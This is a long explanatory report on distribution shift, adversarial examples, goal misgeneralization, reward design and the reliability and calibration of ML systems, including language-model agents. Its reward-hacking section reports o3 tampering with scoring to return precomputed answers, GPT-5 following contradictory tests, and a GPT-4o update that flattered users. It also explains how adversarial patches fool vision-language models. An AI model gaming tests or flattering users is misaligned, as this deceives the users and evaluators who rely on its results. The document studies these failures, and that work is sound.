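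Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. In both the training images and the Spanish ones, patients with Covid were positioned differently from those without it, so a network could use position to tell them apart. Testing at a new hospital still gives a fair estimate of the error rate there, but it can't show that the network is detecting signs of the disease, and accuracy may fall if staff start positioning patients differently.

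Careful data collection removes some of these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut. The networks found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset that passes these tests may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

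### When the answer leaks into the data

Data leakage is a related mistake, in which researchers train a model on information it will not have in use. The NIH collection, for example, holds 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. If researchers divided the images at random, many patients would have images in both the training set and the test set, and a network could score well by recognising individual patients. When the data identified patients, Zech et al. and DeGrave et al. avoided this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

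An image can also leak its label through signs of treatment. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A network that learns to find tubes may miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients in an emergency department. A test at a second hospital might not reveal the problem, because doctors there use tubes too.

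Leakage inflates a model's score even for patients exactly like those in the study. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed research that uses machine learning and found that leakage had led to overoptimistic results in many scientific fields.

### Same test score, different behaviour

Even when the data contain no leak and the test set is large, several models may do equally well on the test and behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification and distinguish it from cases in which the training data favour the wrong answer. For example, if doctors draw ink around the skin lesions they think are cancerous, the ink is a useful clue in the training data, and any accurate model can be expected to learn to use it. With underspecification, by contrast, several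 rules fit the data equally well, and which one the model learns depends on chance.

An epidemic gives a simple example. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2, so early case counts cannot separate the two. The largest share of the population infected at once is

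1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

which comes to about 30% for the first pair of values and 4.5% for the second.

To look for the same problem in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes chance choices in training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, so the test gave developers almost no reason to prefer one copy over another.

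D'Amour and colleagues then tested the copies on damaged versions of the test photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. They repeated this with 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | Big Transfer |
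|---|---|---|
| Usual ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the usual test, though this variation was still much smaller than the drop from 76% to 20% that all the copies shared. Scores on the usual test were a poor guide to which copies would do best on damaged photographs. Copies with similar average scores also made different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

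Medical models that performed alike on familiar data also differed on new data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. They also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. The models were about equally accurate for British participants, but their accuracy varied much more for other participants, and the correlation between a model's accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135.

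If a company retrains a model with the same code and gets the same test score, it still needs to repeat its tests under unusual conditions.

### Changes chosen by an adversary

An adversary can look for the change to an image that does the most damage, whereas blur and new cameras don't target any particular weakness in a model. According to *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026), Szegedy and colleagues first identified adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer.

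Someone with access to the network can find such a change fairly easily, because the calculation that adjusts the weights during training can also show which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss.

The change can be tiny because an image contains so many numbers. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and let the attacker change each value by at most ε. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, the score changes by

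ε × Σ|wᵢ|

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only ε × √(Σwᵢ²). If all the weights are equally large, the targeted change moves the score √d times as far. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the difference is almost 400-fold. Deep networks often behave roughly like weighted sums when the image changes only slightly.

Underspecification also affects robustness. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer of weights is fixed at random. A small shift aimed at one such network tripled its error but barely affected an equally accurate network with different random weights. Keeping a model secret is still not a reliable defence, because researchers have developed attacks that transfer from one model to another. Khaitan and Banerjee mention a theoretical argument that every classification task limits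 how robust any model can be, but it does not prove that harmful changes are always easy to find.

### Larger models, broader data and road scenes

Larger networks trained on more data have narrowed some of these gaps. ResNet-50 scored 56 points below its usual result on pixelated photographs, while Big Transfer scored 31 points below its own. Both networks date from 2020 or earlier.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested newer models. They compared six object detectors with five vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction. Each model had to draw a box around the only person in a picture. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

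On three collections of ordinary photographs, the models found between 83% and 100% of people. On 999 street scenes from a public dataset from the driverless-car company Waymo, they found between 27.6% and 90.7%, and every model did worse than it had on the ordinary photographs. The study did not test Waymo's own driving software. The three conventional detectors, which recognise a fixed list of objects, found 66% to 76% of people in the street scenes. Five of the eight models that search for whatever a text describes found 87% to 91%, but InternVL3-2B found only 27.6%. InternVL3-2B has about nine times as many weights as the best performer, so size alone does not explain the differences.

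Liang and colleagues then designed an adversarial patch for each model, a square pattern placed over the middle of the person, as if printed on a shirt. Covering part of a person can cause a miss by itself, so they counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square. On ordinary photographs, the patches made the vision-language models miss the person in 9% to 58% of these pictures and made the detectors do so in 18% to 78%.

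Some models drew no box, while others drew one around the patch or in another wrong place. The table shows each kind of failure as a share of the pictures that counted.

| Model | Ordinary photographs: no box | Ordinary photographs: wrong box | Waymo scenes: no box | Waymo scenes: wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 72.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector that takes text) | 49.4% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
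| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0% | 20.1% | 0% | 39.7% |

The effect of a patch depends largely on how the model produces its answer. InternVL3-2B begins with a special symbol that opens a box, so a patch that suppresses the symbol prevents the box. Qwen3-VL-2B always writes coordinates as ordinary text, so a patch can only move the box. In the street scenes, however, InternVL3-2B also drew wrong boxes far more often than it drew none.

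Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because the software that receives a wrong box may be unable to distinguish it from a correct one, while a missing box at least signals a failure. But a missing box signals a failure only when a person is known to be in the picture, as in this test, where every picture contained one person. For software that plans a car's route, a missing box could equally mean that the road is empty.

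The attacks were also easier than they would be on a street, because Liang and colleagues added the patches digitally instead of photographing printed ones, and had full access to each model. Their vision-language models had at most about four billion weights, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

### From laboratory shifts to use

Researchers can test a model by artificially damaging any photograph, but passing such a test is weak evidence of robustness in use. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often led to little or no robustness to natural differences between datasets. Koh and colleagues cite a training method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but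 consistently reduced it on satellite images. Artificial tests are more useful when they closely imitate the real problem. In another study Koh and colleagues cite, training with artificial blur improved results on naturally blurry photographs.

Model rankings can carry over to new data better than scores do. The order of the models hardly changed between the old and new ImageNet tests, so a buyer could have used the old test to choose a model but would have overestimated its accuracy on the new pictures. When two models have nearly the same score, as D'Amour and colleagues' copies did, the ranking is unreliable too.

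A hospital can validate a clinical product on its own patients instead of relying on such tests. For rare events, such as a camera failure in a moving car, developers may never collect enough real cases. A laboratory test can then show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen on the road.

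## Tests of reinforcement learning outside its training conditions

An image classifier labels one picture and then receives the next, and its answer has no effect on which picture that is. A policy's actions, by contrast, partly determine what it observes next. Let d_π(s) be how often policy π ends up in situation s. The policy's average loss is then

Σ d_π(s) × loss(π, s), summed over all situations s

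Changing a policy changes both its loss in each situation and how often it encounters each situation, which is why small errors can compound. In reinforcement learning, the policy also collects its own training data, so it learns little about situations that its actions rarely lead to.

Reinforcement learning can also fail because the reward only stands in for what designers want. The reward has to be a number that a computer can calculate, such as points in a game or a thumbs-up from a user. A policy can earn a high reward in training by behaving in a way that is useless or harmful elsewhere.

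### New levels of familiar games

Researchers long tested game-playing policies on the same Atari games used for training. The policies kept meeting nearly identical situations, so a high score could come from memorised moves. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained policies on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on levels not used in training.

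Policies trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels in almost every game. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. OpenAI's announcement of the games, *Procgen Benchmark*, gives a lower figure of 500 to 1,000 levels, but that is roughly the number at which policies begin to cope with new levels at all.

In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues had the policies always play the levels in the same order and go back to the first level after a failure. In most games the policies became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Larger networks generalised better.

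*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained policies with random button-pressing on the same levels, because the gap between a policy's scores on training levels and new levels does not show whether it has learned anything useful for the new ones. After a short training run on 200 levels, policies for the game Heist scored 2.88 on new levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference chance could explain. Longer training raised the score on the training levels to almost twice that of random play but did not improve the score on new levels.

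Keshari also found that the method of choosing actions could determine whether trained networks beat random play. A policy gives each action a probability, and testers can either sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. On new levels of the game Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. In another game, Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better. A published score therefore means little without the method used to choose actions.

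### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Some policies keep their skills in new conditions but use them for something other than the intended goal. In the Procgen game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The character usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

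During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not favour the intended rule. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where a policy acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one. It resembles a shortcut in image recognition, except that the policy applies a whole set of skills to the wrong goal. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal could do more harm than clumsiness, and a tester who checks only whether the system moves competently will miss the problem.

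The same problem appeared in other games. A policy trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Another policy was trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and earned rewards only for opening chests. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worth nothing.

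The CoinRun result is less stark than it sounds, because a character that runs to the right will touch many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, a standard policy got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline policy in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard policy being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline for comparison, the 59% success rate could look like partial understanding of the goal, which it probably isn't.

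More varied training largely solves this problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a policy that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then handled coins placed anywhere in the level. But designers can vary the coin's position only if they anticipate that it might change.

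*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to minimise its largest expected regret instead of maximising its average score. Regret is the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the policy's score. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies away from the right-hand end in one level out of 10,000. Ignoring it there lowers the average score by at most 0.001 points, too little to affect ordinary training. Regret on that level could be as high as 10, so the proposed training gives the level full weight despite its rarity. In simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the policy required by the theory. They also work only if the training program can generate the rare level.

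### Racing drones on changed tracks

Drone racing tests a policy in physical conditions that a simulator can't fully reproduce. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that used only its onboard camera, sensors and computer. It won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent.

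All these races took place on one track, and the team had used flight data from that track to make the simulator more realistic. Kaufmann and colleagues write that Swift could fail if the light changed the track's appearance, and that they had not trained it to recover from a crash. Human pilots can adapt to changed light and recover from crashes. The National Academies committee states that champions easily outflew a learned policy once the track changed, but it gives no race results, so we can't tell from its statement how much advantage the drone lost.

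A later experiment by the same Zurich laboratory provides better evidence. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on a simple oval with eight gates and tested it in simulation on six other tracks. It never completed any of them, while policies trained separately for each track always succeeded. Training with randomly moved gates was enough to complete only two of the six tracks.

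The team then trained a second policy to design the practice tracks. They rewarded it for layouts of medium difficulty, so the tracks became harder as the racing policy improved. The racing policy trained this way completed every run on all six tracks, both in simulation and with a real drone, although an external camera system gave the real drone its exact position. On most tracks it was either faster than a specialist or at most a second slower per lap, but on one it took 10.2 seconds compared with the specialist's 7.4.

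The policy succeeded in every run with two gates sliding back and forth at 0.6 metres per second, a condition absent from its training, but its success rate fell to 31% at 0.75 metres per second. New layouts remain a problem for other methods. The policy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), for example, avoids obstacles in new places but fails on new tracks.

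*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drone flown by a learned policy beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The competition's organisers, rather than the policy's developers, supplied the drone, chose the hall and laid out the track. The drone's fastest run took 16.56 seconds, and no recorded human time in the tournament came within two seconds of that. However, the organisers recorded no finishing time for the three humans in their races against the drone, or for either drone in the final.

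This success shows that a learned policy can work at a new site, but it gives little evidence of how well one would fly an unknown course. The team trained several of its controllers during the competition. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone had no preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe a method that compares camera images with a map of the gates.

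The researchers' most reliable controller completed 88.4% of 43 flights, and they attribute most of the mishaps to development or hardware problems. The simulator predicted lap times well. It was less accurate about crash rates, which matter more for safety, because it did not model the vision system's errors in real flight.

### Opponents that search for weaknesses

An opponent in a board game can steer play towards positions that a policy handles badly. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its training included few positions that a player of its own strength would avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

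The opponent did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. Its main attack was to lead KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attacks on the retrained versions. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another attack, which used a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. KataGo examined about 65,000 positions before each move in those games, but this much search did not prevent the losses.

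The attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 56%, which suggests that the defences made attacks harder. The program still lost more than half its games against the attacker, a striking failure for one that almost no human can beat in normal play. Such failures matter most where someone has a reason to search for weaknesses, as with a fraud filter, and less in a cooling system, which has no opponent.

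### Robots in changed scenes

Robot foundation models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, though some add reinforcement learning. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 of these models in simulation on tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Some tests changed the scene before the task began, for example by moving an object or camera. Others changed it during the task, for example by adding an obstacle or moving the target.

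Success rates fell by an average of 32 percentage points in the changed scenes and 26.5 points under mid-task disturbances. The table shows some of the policies, including RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Usual conditions | Changed scene | Disturbance during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
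| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| RIPT-VLA | 87.9% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Scores in normal conditions predicted robustness poorly. FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 in normal conditions but lower in both other tests. Some failures also suggest that policies had learned a routine for each task, since the policies made the same grasping movement after the target object had disappeared and followed almost the same path when meaningless symbols replaced the instruction.

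Combined changes reduced success far more than single ones. π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time with one change and 92.5% with another. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 65% of the time with both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. A manufacturer that tests one change at a time could therefore badly overestimate how well its robot will work in a cluttered kitchen with poor light.

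Simple measures helped in some cases. Pausing the robot after a disturbance raised the success rate by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies, but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. Additional training on eight other tasks, with ten demonstrations each, raised π0.5's success rate from 20% to 96% when an obstacle blocked the robot's path, but only from 8% to 21% when the camera position changed. These results come from a simulator and from changes the researchers selected, so they do not show how often a robot would fail in a real workplace.

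A robot could also stop and call for help if it recognised that it was about to fail. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that estimate the risk of failure from a policy's internal activity and raise an alarm when that risk passes a threshold. The threshold comes from earlier successful runs, so it may be wrong when conditions change. They measured the detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught.

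For one policy on a real robot arm, an existing failure detector scored 0.41. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's data raised its score to 0.54, but the robot failed so often that always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. With another policy on the same kind of arm, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

### Judging a policy from hospital records

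Developers can't let a system fail thousands of times on patients, as they can with a simulated robot, so Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used old patient records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat partly with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and doses of these treatments into 25 combinations, one of which was chosen every four hours. The reward depended on whether the patient survived. They estimated that the learned policy was better than the doctors' treatment, and found the lowest death rate among patients whose actual doses had matched its recommendations.

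No patient had received treatment from the policy, so this estimate depended on reweighting the records. If μ is the doctors' practice and π the new policy, a common method multiplies each patient's outcome by

Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ), taken over all decisions t

where aₜ is the dose that the doctor gave in state sₜ. Patients whose treatment resembles the new policy count for more. If the policy recommends exactly one dose each time, a single different dose reduces the patient's weight to zero.

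If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time, independently at each of 18 decisions, only about 180 of 10,000 patients will receive the recommended treatment throughout. At 50% agreement, probably none will. Researchers can soften the policy so that it gives every dose some probability, but a few patients may still dominate the result. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, discussed this weakness in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), with sepsis as their example.

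The comparison of death rates is also distorted by how sick the patients were. Doctors tend to give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. A rule that recommended low doses for everyone would match the treatment of many healthier patients, and those patients would have a low death rate even if the rule were useless. Statistical adjustment can correct for illness that the records describe, but not for anything a doctor noticed and did not write down. A controlled trial could remove this problem, but more records of the same kind would not.

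### When the reward is the problem

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the policy learned the wrong thing from it. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, developers may want a language model to write a program that works, but the reward measures only whether the program passes a set of tests. The model can earn that reward by writing a good program, by writing one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or by altering the tests. Training strengthens whichever behaviour earns the reward, unless someone notices and changes the scoring.

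In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 hacked the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the difference arose because the model could see the full scoring code in the first set. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster, but it instead found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it.

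For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by following the tests instead of the instructions. This let them detect hacking without judging each solution by hand. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Both studies looked for conditions in which hacking was possible and tempting, so their figures are not rates for everyday programming. But they show that passing tests can be weak evidence that a program does what its user asked for.

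User approval is an even less reliable measure of usefulness, because people may approve of an answer that flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the updated model was too agreeable. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

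Automatic evaluations of the new version looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its checks and went ahead with the release. The trial, like the reward, measured what users liked, so it could miss the same problems. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

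### Where reinforcement learning works in use

Some commercial products nevertheless rely on reinforcement learning, and language models are the most widely used example. Training them this way differs from deploying a robot that learns while it works, because developers can reward many kinds of task, test the finished model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI has done.

Reinforcement learning has also controlled industrial equipment directly. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report live experiments at two commercial sites, where a learned policy cut energy use by about 9% and 13% while staying within the operators' limits. Meters measure a cooling plant's energy use, so the reward is close to the actual goal. Temperatures also change slowly enough for ordinary control software to take over before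 a poor decision does much damage, whereas there is no time for this when a racing drone misjudges a gate.

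## Tests of whether language models are consistent and know when they are wrong

Thermometers in a cooling plant show when a learned policy is failing, but users of language models rarely have a comparable measurement. Someone who can't check a model's answer can ask again to see whether it changes, or ask how confident the model is. The usefulness of these checks depends on how much the model's results vary between attempts and whether its confidence matches its accuracy, both of which researchers have measured.

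### Five runs of the same task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database, for example to issue a refund. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

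Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where the model allowed it. Results can still vary at that setting because the servers' arithmetic rounds slightly differently depending on how many other requests they are handling.

Outcome consistency is the average of (2q − 1)² over all tasks, where q is the agent's success rate on a task. Success in four of five runs gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and success in three of five gives 0.04. A task scores 1 whether the agent succeeds in every run or fails in every run. With only five runs, chance agreement between them raises the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success in each run should score 0, but will score 0.2 on average.

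Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used on the same task also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Failing a task repeatedly also counts as consistency, which could explain some of the result.

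Developers often report simpler measures, such as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds or the chance that all of them do. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the first measure is 99.97% and the second is 33%. The first is relevant to a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep one that passes a trustworthy check, while the second is needed by an airline that wants to treat five customers the same way when they make the same request.

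OpenAI used the stricter measure for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A company would need the results for each question to know which ones to keep away from the model.

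### Reworded requests, failing tools and broken rules

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the conditions of the tasks. They used a language model to reword each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered details such as field names and date formats. For each kind of change, they divided the agent's accuracy under the change by its original accuracy and capped the result at 1. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.75.

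Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. They differed much more in how well they handled rewording, and the latest models showed only modest improvement. An agent might therefore recover from a failed database query but mishandle a customer who says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The near-perfect scores when tools failed may partly reflect easy tests, since Rabanser and colleagues tested only some of the changes that agents encounter in use.

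The safety measure on τ-bench used a language model to check transcripts for violations of four rules, such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the correct amount. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Severe violations were rare, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all models.

### Stated confidence and actual success

After each task, the agents rated their own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues sorted the N tasks into groups by stated confidence. If group b has n_b tasks, an average confidence of c_b and a success rate of y_b, the calibration score is

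1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

An agent can have a good calibration score even if its confidence ratings don't help users tell its failures from its successes. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 tasks out of 100. Agent A always states 70% confidence. Agent B states 95% on every task it gets right and 30% on every task it gets wrong. Agent A gets a perfect calibration score of 1, while Agent B scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 0.875. Yet users could identify every failure only from Agent B's ratings, because Agent A gives every task the same rating.

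Discrimination measures this second ability as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, the same quantity as the AUC used for chest X-rays. The Brier score combines the two abilities by averaging the squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues subtract that average from 1, so a higher score is better.

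| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 (chance) | 1.00 |
| Brier score, subtracted from 1 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A recent model may therefore estimate fairly how often it is right without being able to identify its mistakes. The agents gave their ratings after finishing, so the study does not show whether they could have predicted failure in time for a user to give the task to a person.

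Mistakes in a benchmark can make a model look overconfident. If an agent solves a task and states high confidence, but the answer key is wrong, the evaluation counts a confident error. Rabanser and colleagues found much better calibration on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set of 50.

### Does enough capability make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and the Brier score, equally weighted, into an overall reliability score. This score rose only slightly over the period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, even though accuracy improved substantially.

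Rabanser and colleagues accept that better models would solve the problem if they became perfectly accurate, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can justifiably state 100% confidence. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

Under the consistency formula, an agent with overall accuracy A has a consistency of at least (2A − 1)². This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, so one can infer almost nothing about consistency from accuracy at that level. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so the objection is stronger as accuracy approaches 100%. The formula also means that a model whose accuracy rises from 10% to 50% may become less consistent, because it now solves some tasks some of the time. The objection is weaker for robustness, since an agent could solve every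 task in a benchmark and still fail when users phrase their requests differently.

High consistency is not always desirable. Someone asking for party ideas, for example, wants different suggestions each time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend choosing measures that suit the use.

Their results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of connecting software, and other software could produce a different pattern. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in products that use a higher temperature. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement, which can be far too generous in other settings. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a test on 240 freelance projects in which human evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's work, while an AI judge's score was almost three times as high. However, the judge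 ranked the models correctly. If the same holds for rule-breaking, the improvement between generations is more trustworthy than the violation rates.

### How networks become overconfident

An image network turns its final scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues showed that the deep networks of the time were often overconfident, more so than smaller networks from the 1990s. Their simple remedy was to divide every score by a number T before the conversion:

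pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Developers choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy most closely on held-out data. If two answers have scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the first is 98% when T = 1 and 88% when T = 2. The order of the answers stays the same, so the correction changes the network's confidence but not its accuracy.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested calibration methods on changed data. Calibration worsened as the test images became more damaged, and a correction chosen on familiar images did not prevent this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked better than most alternatives. These results concern older networks, but the same problem applies to any correction that developers fit to one set of data and use on another.

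A language model has two kinds of confidence. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it can also write a sentence such as "I am 90% sure", as the agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study did. Pre-training encourages calibration of the next-word probabilities, because the usual loss is lowest when each word's probability equals the frequency with which that word follows. Later training has other goals. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, and that the match was worse after later training.

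Later training does not have to harm calibration, since the recent models whose stated confidence was better calibrated had also gone through it. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers now train for calibration, but they can't confirm this because companies keep their training methods secret.

### Why all-or-nothing grading rewards guessing

A plausible false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. Some of these statements resemble a student's guesses in an exam. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why both stages of training could produce this behaviour.

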